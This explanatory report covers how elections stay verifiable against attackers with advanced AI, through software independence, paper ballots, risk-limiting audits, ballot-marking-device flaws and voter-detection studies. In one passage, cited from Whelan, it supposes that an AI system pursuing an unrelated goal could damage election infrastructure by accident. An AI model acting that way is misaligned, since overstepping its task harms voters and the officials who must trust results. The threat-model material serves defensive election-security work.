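# Keeping elections verifiable against adversaries with advanced AI

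## How a vote becomes a result, and what it means to verify one

Election verification means checking an announced result against evidence that does not depend on the machines and officials that produced it. An election is verifiable when it leaves enough of this evidence for outsiders, including the losing side, to determine whether the reported winner won. The field developed around voting computers, and almost every jurisdiction in the United States counts its votes by machine. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) puts the turning point at about 2004, by which time most experts accepted that fraudulent software on a machine with no paper record could steal votes without leaving a trace. Computer scientists and statisticians have since developed ways to check a computer's count without trusting the computer. Much of that work predates capable AI, so how well each method withstands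 an attacker who has AI depends on its assumptions.

Verifying an election nearly always means checking the outcome, or who won each contest, rather than the exact vote totals. If a count is off by forty votes in a contest decided by forty thousand, the outcome is still correct. Every counting method makes some errors, including hand counting, so almost any large election would fail a test that required exact totals.

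### From the pen mark to the certificate

At a typical American polling place, a poll worker finds the voter's name in the poll book, the list of people eligible to vote there, records the check-in and hands over a ballot. The voter fills in ovals with a pen, producing a hand-marked paper ballot, and feeds it into an optical scanner. Some polling places instead use ballot-marking devices (BMDs), which are touchscreen computers that print the voter's choices on paper. Either way, the sheet is a voter-verifiable paper record, meaning the voter can check it before casting it, and officials keep it for audits and recounts. It is voter-verified only if the voter does check it, and Appel and Stark argue that most voters do not check BMD printouts.

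The scanner takes a digital picture of the sheet, called the ballot image, and its software decides which marks are votes and stores them in an electronic cast-vote record (CVR). According to *Cast Vote Records Common Data Format Specification Version 1* (2020), a data standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each sheet of a ballot usually gets its own CVR. Making a CVR takes some interpretation, and voters see almost none of the process. If a contest allows three choices and the voter marks two, the CVR shows two votes and one undervote, which must add up to three. The software can flag a doubtful mark for a person to settle, and the standard allows separate versions of the record as first scanned, after the contest rules are applied, and after human review.

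Tabulation means adding up the cast vote records (CVRs). When the polls close, a precinct scanner prints its totals, and poll workers take the printout, the memory device and the ballots back to the elections office, where staff combine the precinct totals and publish them. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* explains that these figures are unofficial even when every precinct has reported. Some mail ballots may still be on their way, and officials have yet to rule on the provisional ballots, which go to people whose eligibility was in doubt on election day.

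The next step is the canvass, the official check and adding-up of results before certification. The commission's *Guide to the Canvass* describes how officials compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who checked in, precinct by precinct, because a county-wide total can hide a precinct where people received the wrong ballot. They confirm that cast, spoiled and unused ballots add up to the number sent out. They also compare the published figures with the machines' printouts and review the chain of custody, the record of who held the ballots and equipment, and when.

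These checks catch a precinct that somebody left out, or a box that went through the scanner twice. They would not catch a scanner that read 500 ballots and moved 30 votes from one candidate to another. There would still be 500 voters and 500 ballots, and the printout would still match the published figure, since both came from the same machine. To find that error, somebody has to look at the marks on the paper. Officials do this in a post-election tabulation audit, which MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* describes as a comparison of paper records with the totals from the voting system. A recount also goes back to the ballots, but it covers one contest, usually because the margin was small or a candidate asked for it. Audits are routine and mostly happen whatever the margin.

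The process formally ends with certification, when officials sign a statement that the results are a true account of the votes. Local certification usually happens between one and thirty days after Election Day, according to the commission's *Guide to Election Certification*. A board or a single county clerk may sign the statement, and some states hold their audits only after certification.

### Why votes are harder to check than bank balances

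People who bank by phone often ask why they cannot vote with the same assurance. CircleID's *Once Again, Why Internet Voting Doesn't Work* (2020), an article on a trade site for internet engineers, explains that a bank keeps a complete record of where money came from and where it went, and can usually reverse a payment if the customer objects. An election cannot keep a record that connects voters to their votes. Officials must make sure that each person voted at most once and count every vote, without being able to tell who cast which one. The same site's *What Does Blockchain Have to Do with Voting?* (2019) gives the example of Diebold, which built voting machines along the lines of its cash machines. Auditors check a cash machine by tying each transaction to a customer, so their method was useless for ballots.

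Without secrecy, checking would be easy. If everyone votes by a show of hands, everyone in the room can count the votes, but anyone in the room can also threaten or bribe the voters, as *Is your vote truly secret?* (2023) points out. Keeping other people from seeing the ballot does not quite solve this, because a voter who can take away proof of a vote can sell the vote, and an employer or a husband can demand to see the proof. So voters must not be able to get a receipt that proves how they voted, even if they want one. Researchers call this receipt-freeness, which *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) defines as a voter's inability to construct such a proof for a third party. Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* adds a reason that matters more as automation improves. If voters had receipts, an attacker could buy votes in bulk over the internet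 and use software to check that the sellers had voted as agreed.

Ballot secrecy makes verification harder. Voters who use ordinary paper ballots get no record of how their votes were counted, and nobody can look up a ballot by name once it is in the box. A voter who says a machine printed the wrong choice cannot prove it, so officials cannot tell a valid complaint from a mistaken or malicious one. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) describes a tension between providing convincing evidence that the outcome is correct and providing convincing assurance that no evidence exists of how any given person voted. In practice, most evidence about an election therefore concerns the ballots as a whole rather than any single vote.

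### Security, correctness and evidence

Arguments about elections tend to confuse security, correctness and evidence, though an election can have any one of these without the others. A system is secure if attackers cannot interfere with it. An outcome is correct if the right candidate won. Evidence is whatever lets someone who was not there tell that the outcome is correct.

Louisiana is the last state to use paperless machines statewide on Election Day, Gibson (2026) reports in the Axios article *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026*. Those machines may have recorded every vote correctly for years, but there is no independent record to check them against. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, the scanners were also open to attack in principle, but officials could check their results by counting the paper ballots by hand. According to figures that Appel and Stark cite, the hand recount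 agreed with the scanners to 99.99 percent, and only about one vote in 10,000 was too ambiguous for the state's canvassing board to interpret.

Confusing the three leads to mistakes in both directions. Someone who hears that a machine can be hacked may conclude that the election was stolen. An official who has good reason to think nothing was stolen may reply that the machines are secure. Neither conclusion follows. In remarks quoted by Gibson, Stark, the Berkeley statistician who developed the leading method of auditing paper ballots, compared a software flaw to a key left under a doormat, which does not mean that anyone has opened the door.

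The same distinction explains why laboratory testing of voting equipment cannot show that an election's result is correct. A test shows how a machine behaved in the laboratory. Appel and Stark point out that machines never work perfectly, and that voters need to know whether the machines worked well enough in a given election to find the true winner.

### What the attacker can do

Bernhard and colleagues assume that nobody involved in an election can expect those with a stake in the result to trust them. Voters, poll workers, designers and manufacturers are all potential adversaries. An attacker with advanced AI fits this threat model reasonably well, and three capabilities matter.

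The attacker can compromise software in the scanners, the BMDs or the office computers that combine the totals. Machines kept off the internet can still be infected, because officials have to load the contests and candidates onto each one before every election, and malicious code can travel with that data. AI makes these attacks easier, since models can now do much of the search for flaws that once needed scarce specialists.

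An attacker can forge media, such as a video of workers destroying ballots, a recording of an official admitting fraud, or a fake page of results. These forgeries make true evidence hard to recognise, though they do not alter any votes. AI makes forgery faster, so an attacker can respond to the day's events while votes are still being counted.

The attacker can also deceive officials, threaten them or find some who are willing to help. AI lets the attacker target many more officials, because tailoring an approach to every county clerk in the country no longer requires a large staff.

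In October 2016 Tom Hicks, a member of the Election Assistance Commission, said it would take an army to hack into the American voting system. Bernhard and colleagues quote the remark at the head of their paper. His argument rested on the amount of labour required, and AI can supply that labour. Gibson reports that the Princeton researcher Max Springer used public voter records and about $20 in AI credits to reconstruct the order in which people had cast nearly all the in-person ballots in the Georgia counties he studied. The underlying flaw, public since 2022, threatens the secrecy of votes but does not affect the count. The case is therefore evidence that exploiting a known weakness has become cheap, but not that changing a result has.

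### The argument for evidence-based elections

A 2012 paper by Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner, quoted by Election Academy (2012), proposed that an election should "produce convincing evidence that it found the real winners" or else report that it cannot. This is a different aim from defending every machine against such an attacker. Their formula, which *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) repeats, is that evidence equals auditability plus auditing. The system has to leave a trail worth checking, and somebody has to check it. Stark and Wagner thought that requiring such checks would improve accuracy more than certifying equipment in advance, and would give counties a reason to buy machines that are easy to audit.

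Appel and Stark later turned the idea into principles for legislation. Their case comes down to five premises:

1. The paper records what the voters chose.
2. The paper is kept complete and unaltered until the checking is over.
3. People read a random sample of it.
4. A bad finding leads to a full hand count, and that count binds.
5. The public can see that all this was done.

Suppose hostile software reports the loser of a contest as the winner. The ballots still show the true winner, because voters marked them and nobody has changed them since. A random sample will probably look like the whole pile, so it will probably fail to support the reported result. The audit must then continue to a full hand count, which shows who won and replaces the machine's result. If all five premises hold, a wrong outcome is unlikely to stand, whatever the software does. A sample can still mislead by chance,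 and a risk-limiting audit (RLA) limits that chance to a maximum called the risk limit.

If any premise is missing, the argument fails in a specific way. If the paper does not show what voters chose, an accurate count of it may produce the wrong winner. Ballots that may have been "tampered with, replaced, augmented, or lost" (*A Declaration of Software Independence*, 2023) are not reliable evidence, so Appel and Stark want a compliance audit first, to check that the paper trail is complete and intact enough to rely on. If machines reread the ballots, or people read the machine's images of them, the audit relies on the system it is supposed to check. Appel and Stark liken this to asking a defendant whether he is guilty. A sample that reveals a wrong winner achieves little if the law still lets the certified result stand. And if an audit is held in private, outsiders have only the officials'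 word for it, even if it was done perfectly. Appel and Stark say the public must be able not only to observe the audit but also to verify that it did not stop too soon.

Making the count of paper ballots binding also gives power to anyone who can get access to them. Appel and Stark acknowledge that an audit of an untrustworthy paper trail could replace a correct outcome with an incorrect one. An attacker who failed to compromise the software might still win by tampering with ballots in storage, and theft or seizure of the ballots could leave nothing fit to count.

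The argument also has limits that no audit removes. Verified Voting, a nonprofit that promotes paper ballots and audits, notes in *The Role of Risk-Limiting Audits in Evidence-Based Elections* that an RLA cannot show whether the voting system was hacked or whether voters looked at their ballots. Counting the paper also doesn't help an eligible voter whom a poll worker wrongly turned away. Appel and Stark treat the opportunity to vote as a separate requirement and include eligibility checks in the compliance audit.

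The argument is attractive against an attacker with AI because little of it concerns software. Where voters mark ballots by hand, compromised code by itself defeats none of the five premises, however easy it becomes to produce. Where a computer prints the ballot, compromised code may defeat the premise about recording what voters chose. Manipulated officials threaten much more: the custody of the paper, the honest reading of the sample and the willingness to be bound by a hand count. Forged media threaten the public's ability to see what was done. The following sections test the premises against these threats.

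As of 2026, most of the paper records needed to verify a US election exist. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) estimates that 96 percent of US voters this year would use a ballot with a paper trail they could check. Of all voters, 69 percent would mark that ballot by hand and 27 percent would use a BMD, while the remaining 4 percent would vote on paperless machines. Bernhard and colleagues put the share with paper at about three quarters in the 2016 presidential election. They also argued that even 100 percent would not have been enough, because no state had adequate rules for preserving the paper or for examining it by hand.

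There is no credible evidence that anyone has exploited flaws in voting systems to change an election result, as Gibson reported a few days before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. This is more reassuring where officials have checked the paper records than in Louisiana, where a successful theft might have left no evidence. On election night, Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) described a day of voting mostly without interference and named paper ballots among the safeguards. The statement came out as the polls were closing, before officials had reconciled the records or completed the audits.

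## Software independence: results that do not rest on trusted code

Evidence-based elections depend on a voting system whose mistakes can be detected outside its own software. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST named this requirement software independence in 2006, in a draft for the committee that advises on federal standards for voting equipment. Rivest (2008) set it out in full in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*. In a software-independent system, no "(undetected) change or error" in the programs can lead to an "undetectable change or error" in the outcome of an election.

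### Reading the definition

"Undetected" means that nobody has noticed a problem, while "undetectable" means that nobody could. Most software contains flaws that nobody has noticed, and the definition allows them unless they could change the winner without leaving evidence. Rivest put "undetected" in brackets because officials can deal with known faults in other ways.

Rivest requires evidence of a wrong outcome to come from outside the software, because examining the software itself is too hard. If the software counted as evidence, almost any machine would qualify as software-independent, since an expert with unlimited time might in principle find the malicious instructions.

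The phrase "change or error" covers both attacks and programmers' mistakes, so applying the test does not require establishing a motive. Rivest asks the reader to imagine an adversary who has the source code and can secretly replace any of the software, and to consider whether that adversary could alter the outcome without fear of detection. More realistically, he adds, the adversary represents the limits of software development and testing, since two transposed characters can also produce a wrong result.

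"Outcome" again means the winner, so miscounts that don't change who wins do not violate the definition. A touchscreen that shows one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others does not violate it either, because Rivest regards the correct outcome as undefined until voters have indicated their choices. Such manipulation may matter a great deal, but software independence does not address it.

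Rivest distinguishes weak software independence, which lets people detect a wrong outcome, from strong software independence, which also lets them correct it without rerunning the election. Hand-marked paper ballots allow the strong form because a hand count can replace the machine's count. Ballot-marking devices are disputed because voters who notice misprints may reveal a problem, but nobody can tell from the paper what the other voters meant to choose.

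The difference matters most when an attacker wants disorder more than a particular winner. If officials can detect an error but not correct it, even an attacker they catch has forced a new election, possibly with a different turnout. *Software Independence Revisited*, by Rivest and Virza, explains that Stark and Wagner's framework for evidence-based elections therefore calls for the strong form.

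### Detectable by whom, and with what

Wojciech Jamroga, Peter Ryan, Steve Schneider, Carsten Schürmann and Philip Stark expressed the definition mathematically in *A Declaration of Software Independence* and found gaps in it. Their model separates the software, S, from the rest of the voting system, P, which includes the hardware, procedures and people. It also includes a set A of available audits, each of which examines the evidence from an election and returns "true" or "false".

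In the basic version of the definition, a system is software independent with respect to A if A contains an audit that works for every possible set of votes and every replacement of the software S. The audit works if either the replacement only ever gives results that the correct software could have given, or at least one possible run of the election fails the audit.

Whether a system is software independent depends on which audits people can use. A system may qualify if auditors can apply some expensive forensic method, but not if that method costs too much, takes too long or has no basis in law. A new audit method can also make an old system software independent. Jamroga and colleagues compare this to the arrival of DNA tests in criminal forensics.

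Basic software independence is also a very weak requirement. In one thought experiment, voters mark paper ballots by hand, a scanner reads them and officials publish all the scans. Auditors check the number of scans, recount the votes from them, and compare one randomly chosen paper ballot with its scan. This comparison might expose altered scans, so the system meets the original definition. But the chance of exposure is only the fraction of scans the software altered. In a two-candidate contest with a margin of 2 percentage points, switching slightly more than 1 percent of the votes reverses the result, and this audit would catch it about one time in a hundred.

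Rivest noted that detection should be likely, but his definition does not require it and does not penalise false alarms. A system that rejects every result would satisfy the definition if it is read literally, because no wrong winner would get through.

Jamroga and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of mistake, each under the attack that makes it most likely:

- ε is the largest chance that the check rejects a correct outcome.
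- δ is the largest chance that the check accepts a wrong outcome.

Someone who ignored the evidence and rejected results at random with probability p would reject a correct result with probability ε = p and accept a wrong one with probability δ = 1 − p. These add up to 1, so a useful check must at least have ε + δ < 1. A system with hand-marked ballots in secure storage, reliable eligibility checks and a risk-limiting audit with a 5 percent risk limit has ε = 0 and δ = 0.05. If an automatic full recount replaces the audit, both numbers are zero, provided people count the ballots correctly.

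The public must still trust something other than the software, because the definition of software independence covers only changes to the software and assumes that everything else works as it should. Jamroga and colleagues describe a system in which one trusted person counts the paper ballots in private, compares the result with the scanner's and raises an alarm if the two differ. This system is software independent because hostile software cannot change the result unnoticed. But the public has only that person's word for the result, and a dishonest counter could announce any winner.

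On one reading of the original definition, "the software" covers the programs that record votes, count them and report the result. It excludes voter registration, electronic poll books and the software that auditors use. Rivest took a stricter view of poll books. He argued that an electronic poll book is software dependent if it makes no paper record as each voter checks in, because nobody can then establish independently whether the number of ballots is right. Audit software is less worrying because, if its inputs and method are public, anyone who doubts the answer can write another program and repeat the calculation.

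### Louisiana, optical scanners and Antrim County

Louisiana's voting machines are not software-independent. On Election Day the state uses the AVC Advantage, which dates from the early 1990s, according to Big Easy Magazine's *Paperless and Powerless?* (2025). For early voting it uses the ImageCast X, a touchscreen that can produce a paper trail but does not in Louisiana. Both are direct-recording electronic machines (DREs), which store votes in memory. If hostile software recorded the wrong choices, a recount would only reread the same memory. The article covers a 2025 petition for a recount in a sheriff's tax contest. The petitioner argued that machines without individual, auditable paper records violate federal law.

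The Bipartisan Policy Center's figure for voters using paperless machines in 2026 is probably too high. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, estimated that in 2024 nearly 99 percent of registered voters lived where votes had a paper record, and PolitiFact reports that only Louisiana still has machines without a voter-verified paper trail.

The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 18:1362.1* already requires the commission that recommends a replacement voting system to consider only systems with a voter-verified paper record. Buying one has taken much longer. Muller (2026) recounts in *Louisiana courts more voting system vendors ahead of 2028 elections* that a competitor's complaint stopped a contract in 2018, and pressure from people who promoted false claims about the 2020 election halted the next attempt in 2021. Some lawmakers who accepted those claims then wrote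 the act that requires paper, which is a sound rule even though false claims partly motivated it.

In June 2026 Louisiana reopened certification to more vendors and expected to choose a system by the end of the year (Louisiana Secretary of State, *Louisiana Reopens Voting System Certification Process Ahead of New System Procurement*, 2026). In October it invited certified vendors to negotiate (KEDM, *Procurement Solicitation issued for new voting system network*, 2026), and in early December officials were still evaluating the options (WBRZ, *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines*, 2026). A state spokesman told Muller that some parishes would use the new system in 2027 and that the full change would take another two to three years. Some Louisianans may therefore vote on paperless machines in the 2028 presidential election.

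Hand-marked ballots counted by optical scanners are software-independent, and they are Rivest's main example. Voters mark the ballots before any software reads them, so changing the scanner's program leaves the marks intact. Some cryptographic systems are also software-independent, but they achieve it in a different way.

On election night in 2020, unofficial figures in Antrim County, Michigan, put Joe Biden more than 3,000 votes ahead of Donald Trump, although the county reliably votes Republican. The figures were wrong because officials had changed some ballots late in the preparations but had not loaded the updated ballot definitions onto every scanner, so the central computer misread the results from some scanners. The scanners' printed totals were right, and staff used them to correct the figures within days. In December, a hand count of the presidential ballots changed Trump's corrected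 margin of about 3,800 votes by 12 votes.

People could learn who had carried Antrim without settling an argument about the software or voting again. But they noticed the error at once because it was large and implausible. A small deliberate change in a closely divided county would not be so obvious, and officials might find it only if they examined the ballots routinely.

### The federal standard

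Version 2.0 of the federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG 2.0), which the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) adopted in February 2021, requires software independence. Its wording covers hardware faults as well as software faults, and refers to "election results" where Rivest and Wack wrote "outcome". A manufacturer can comply without proving anything about its code. For example, the nonprofit manufacturer VotingWorks explains in its documentation page *Software Independence* that voters mark pre-printed ballots by hand and that auditors can check the scanners' records against the paper.

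The guidelines are voluntary. Federal law does not require states to buy certified equipment, and some states do not use the federal programme, as EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of VVSG 2.0 Certified Voting Systems* (2026) explains. Certification is also slow. The commission certified the first VVSG 2.0 system, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard, in July 2025, more than four years after adopting the standard. Laboratory testing took more than 6,000 hours. A Smartmatic system followed in November 2025, and EAC's *Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026) records that an update to the Hart system was certified in June 2026.

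Very few voters have used this equipment. Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard* reports that five Virginia counties and one city were to use Vanguard for the first time in November 2026. Its *Rankin County, Mississippi Will be the First in the U.S* lists a Mississippi county as another customer. The country has over 8,000 election jurisdictions. The EAC estimates that replacing all voting equipment with VVSG 2.0 systems in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion. It expects officials to replace more than half of the equipment between 2026 and 2032, though not necessarily with VVSG 2.0 systems.

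Software independence is more widespread than these numbers suggest. A county with fifteen-year-old scanners and hand-marked ballots already has it, even if its equipment is certified only to an older standard. The new standard improves security and accessibility in other ways, but most places already have paper ballots.

### Why officials cannot presume the code is clean

The best public evidence that voting software can have serious flaws comes from *Curling v. Raffensperger*, a federal lawsuit over Georgia's voting equipment. In September 2020 the court let the plaintiffs' experts examine an ImageCast X, the model that Louisiana uses without paper and Georgia uses as a BMD for all in-person voters. Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks on the work and found vulnerabilities in nearly every part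 of the system that an attacker might reach. The most serious one would let an attacker who had compromised a single county office computer affect every BMD in the county.

In June 2022 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency responsible for protecting election systems, confirmed nine flaws and urged states to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Halderman knew of no evidence that anyone had used them to change votes. Dominion, the manufacturer, hired the research organisation MITRE to respond. MITRE assumed that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment and judged the attacks "operationally infeasible". Halderman replied that this assumption was false, because insiders in at least one Georgia county had given outsiders repeated access, and unauthorised people had copied and shared the state's voting software. His argument is stronger on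 this point, since MITRE's conclusion depended on controls that had already failed.

A later examination of Dominion equipment that Puerto Rico had used in its 2024 elections produced similar results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence commissioned it from Mojave Research, a small security firm. According to Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work*, the firm found at least 12 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about six weeks. All were already known and had fixes available, in some cases since well before the election.

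Mojave found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws or altered votes. Its chief executive said a group close to the White House was unhappy that he would not declare the 2020 election stolen, so the firm had a reason to report any manipulation it found. But its formal review covered only one system in one jurisdiction, and the firm had wanted another six months to a year to study the data.

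Both examinations took specialists weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company withheld it from the public but gave about fifty organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software. Whelan (2026) reports in *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* that none of them was an election authority or a maker of election technology. Whelan also warns that an AI system pursuing some unrelated goal could damage election infrastructure by accident. Rivest and Wack's definition makes no reference to intent, so it also covers such accidental damage when it affects voting software.

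The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that Mythos increases the existing threat rather than creating a new kind. Since 2016, most states have tightened access to their voter registration databases and begun monitoring their networks, and officials keep paper backups for when technology fails. But the federal government has withdrawn much of its support for election security, and 75 percent of local officials told the Brennan Center that their state or local government had not made up the difference. Hovland (2026), an EAC commissioner, told Congress that the commission's election technology and field services team had 10 people for the whole country.

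Defenders also have AI. *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that experts had used it to find a bug in an independent election information agency's logistics system. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on how quickly officials can install fixes, and the record in Georgia and Puerto Rico is poor.

### Why a better attacker does not weaken the property

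Software independence allows for an attacker who has already broken into the voting machines. Rivest imagines an adversary who can replace every program in the system with their own, and the formal definition covers every possible change to the software. An attacker with advanced AI may break in sooner and more cheaply, but any change they make to the software is one the definition already covers.

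AI raises the chance that the software is compromised, which makes checking its results more important. Suppose the paper ballots are trustworthy and a risk-limiting audit with a 5 percent risk limit leads to a binding hand count whenever the evidence falls short. A wrong outcome stands only if the software produces one and the audit misses it, and the audit has at most a 5 percent chance of missing it. If the chance that the software produces a wrong outcome rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the risk that a wrong outcome stands without an audit rises from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. With the audit, that risk is at most 0.005 percent in the first case and 2.5 percent in the second, and it cannot exceed 5 percent even if the software always names the wrong winner.

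This protection depends on assumptions about everything other than the voting software. Jamroga and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the auditors will proceed but cannot predict which ballots they will draw. Their model can also include the assumptions that nobody can alter marks on paper without a trace or corrupt a group of auditors from several parties. A more capable attacker has good reason to try to break those assumptions instead of attacking the code.

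### Would testing, certification and patching be enough?

Good testing prevents breakdowns on election day, and *A Declaration of Software Independence* recommends keeping it for that reason. Certification is also becoming stricter. Congress now requires penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, according to slides the EAC (2026) presented to state officials. These points partly support the view that the flaws in Georgia and Puerto Rico call for better engineering, and that machines which pass rigorous tests and get prompt updates deserve trust.

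Testing cannot show that software is free of errors. Rivest considered it effectively impossible to establish that complex voting software had no bugs that could change an outcome. Parallel testing, in which officials run sample machines through a mock election, works only if malicious code cannot detect that it is being tested. Checking that a machine runs certified software does not help if that software is flawed. The ImageCast X voting machine had repeatedly passed federal and state certification, and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission said that none of the flaws Halderman reported violated the requirements in force.

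Rivest's case for software independence rested partly on the cost of analysing code, and that argument is weaker now that AI can search code so much faster. But even a perfect analysis would not show that every machine was running the analysed software throughout the voting, so officials would have to establish that separately.

Patching voting software takes time because the fix must also be certified. Dominion's update for the ImageCast X entered federal testing in October 2022 and was certified in March 2023. Georgia then announced that it would not install the update until after the 2024 presidential election. Halderman severely criticised the delay because potential attackers would know which flawed version the state would be using.

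The more serious objection is that software independence requires only that errors be detectable, not that anyone check for them. Suppose a state requires no audit when the margin exceeds 10 percent. Rivest would still call its optical-scan system software independent, because someone could examine the ballots. But hostile software could escape the audit by reporting that the loser had won by more than 10 percent.

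Rivest held that "no audit" should not be an option, and that a wide margin justifies a smaller audit. In Stark and Wagner's formula, which Rivest and Virza later adopted, software independence provides only auditability, not the audit itself.

Jamroga and colleagues make the same distinction between a system that people can verify and an election that they have verified. Their version of software independence depends on which audits the law permits, so a state could also lose it just by forbidding people to examine the ballots by hand, without changing any machines.

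## Paper records: what voters can check and what they do check

A hand count can correct the machine count only if the paper shows what the voters chose. A county can buy a system that produces voter-verifiable records, but voters verify them only if thousands of people read their ballots before scanning them.

The difference between what voters can check and what they do check hardly matters with a hand-marked ballot, because the voter makes the record. Voters do make mistakes with a pen, but Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) point out in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that people who mark ballots by hand have to catch only their own errors, while people who use a BMD must also catch the machine's.

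Computers still lay out the blank ballots. If faulty software put two names in the wrong places, the scanner would credit the wrong candidates. An audit could correct the count, because a person reading the ballot would see a mark beside the name the voter picked. If the software left out a contest, an audit might reveal the omission but could not recover the votes, because nobody had a chance to cast them.

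A ballot-marking device (BMD) prints either a full ballot with the ovals filled in or a short summary of the voter's choices. Many models add a bar code or QR code that contains the same choices, and in some places the scanner counts the code and ignores the text. A voter there who carefully reads every name still hasn't checked what the scanner will count. The sheet also holds two versions of each vote, so the law has to say which one prevails. In 2022, Georgia's rules gave priority to the QR code, even in recounts, according to an updated version of Stark and Xie's 2019 paper *They may look and look, yet not see*. Princeton CITP's *Ballot tabulation by uploading scanned images for OCR is quite insecure* estimates that about 7 percent of voters inspect their printouts carefully, and argues that a hacked BMD could steal their votes too where the scanner counts a QR code.

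A ballot whose code doesn't match its printed text is an easier problem to fix than one with the same wrong name in both. The evidence of a mismatch is on the paper, and an auditor who compares the code with the text will find it. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, thinks attackers would avoid this method because a single mismatched ballot would prove that something had gone badly wrong. He proposes dropping the codes and having scanners read the text, but this would not stop a machine from printing the wrong name in the text.

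### The argument against BMDs for all voters

Appel, DeMillo and Stark start from the premise that a ballot-marking device is a computer, so whoever controls its software can make it show one choice on the screen and print another. Halderman's findings in Georgia make this hard to dispute.

Their second premise is that most voters will not notice. Suppose a machine alters 5 percent of the votes in a contest for a minor office. One voter in ten reads the printout closely enough to see the name, and half of those remember whom they chose. Then 0.25 percent of all voters, or one in 400, will find a wrong vote and ask for a new ballot. The attack still shifts the margin by 9.5 percentage points. (The paper gives 9.75, but each corrected vote moves the margin by two votes, just as each altered one does.)

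Third, a voter who notices a wrong choice on the printout cannot prove that the machine caused it. By the time the paper comes out, a typical BMD has cleared the choices from its screen. Keeping them there would not help, because hacked software could change the display to match the paper. Filming oneself voting would defeat ballot secrecy, and most jurisdictions forbid it. The voter's only evidence is a memory of touching the right name, which is weak because people sometimes touch the wrong one.

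So officials cannot tell a machine fault from a voter's mistake or a lie. If they voided every election in which one voter in 400 complained, a few dishonest voters could cancel any election. A forensic investigation could show that a machine was hacked, but it could not rule out hacking. Even proof that machines misprinted votes would not show who won.

Auditors read the ballots that ballot-marking devices print, so a risk-limiting audit can check only whether the scanners counted those ballots correctly. If the devices printed enough wrong votes, even a perfect hand count would confirm the wrong winner.

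Appel and colleagues use this argument to define two properties that they think every voting system needs:

- A system is *contestable* if, whenever a software error or change alters the outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy.
- A system is *defensible* if, whenever the reported outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is correct, despite any malfunctions.

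Contestability protects the rightful winner when an election is stolen, and defensibility protects the winner of an honest election from false claims of fraud. Both require public evidence, so they are stricter than software independence, which doesn't specify who must detect an error. Under software independence, an error might count as detected when a single voter notices it, even if that voter can't prove it to anyone else. The paper concludes that hand-marked paper ballots, kept secure, counted by machine and audited by hand, are the only practical system with both properties. None of the federally certified ballot-marking devices available in 2020 had either property.

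Defensibility matters more now that anyone can forge a convincing video. If a fake recording showed a BMD switching votes, officials could not use the printouts to refute it, because the printouts would look the same whether or not the machine had switched votes.

### What voters notice

The second premise is about behaviour, so researchers can test it. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Over three days in 2019, 241 people voted there on real voting machines that the researchers had modified. The ballot had 13 contests from the city's 2018 midterm election, and every printout contained one wrong vote. The researchers said they were studying the usability of a new type of machine and did not mention security. An observer noted who looked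 at the printout for at least two seconds, and the team recorded who reported the error to a poll worker.

| Prompt | Voters | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| Reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| At the scanner: the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| At the scanner: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% |
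| List of candidates, plus the official-record message | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| List of candidates, plus the review question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign and the early reminder made no difference to reporting. Reminders at the scanner may have helped, but the groups were small, and 16 percent of 25 people is four people. Reporting improved greatly when voters carried a list of candidates to vote for and a poll worker then asked whether they had reviewed each selection. That result may overstate the benefit, because the researchers generated the lists at random, and people told to vote for unfamiliar names have a reason to check their work. Bernhard and colleagues say that lists voters write for themselves still need to be tested.

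Voters were somewhat better at noticing errors in prominent contests. Among unprompted voters whose error fell in one of the top five contests, such as governor or US senator, 14 percent mentioned it in the exit survey. Of the 44 people who reported a discrepancy in the survey, five thought it could have been their own mistake. Others had checked the screen instead of the printout. When a poll worker asked one participant about the printout, the participant answered, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

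*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) examines whether voters miss altered ballots because they don't look at the printout or because they look and don't notice the changes. The experimenters gave 108 people in Houston a list of candidates and had them vote on a simulated BMD, then secretly changed either one vote or 40 percent of the votes on each person's printed ballot. Of the participants who were reminded to check, both on the ballot and by staff, 44 percent looked at the printout, compared with 2 percent of those who got no reminder. In all, 25 people looked and 19 of them (76 percent) found at least one change, so 17.6 percent of all participants detected an alteration.

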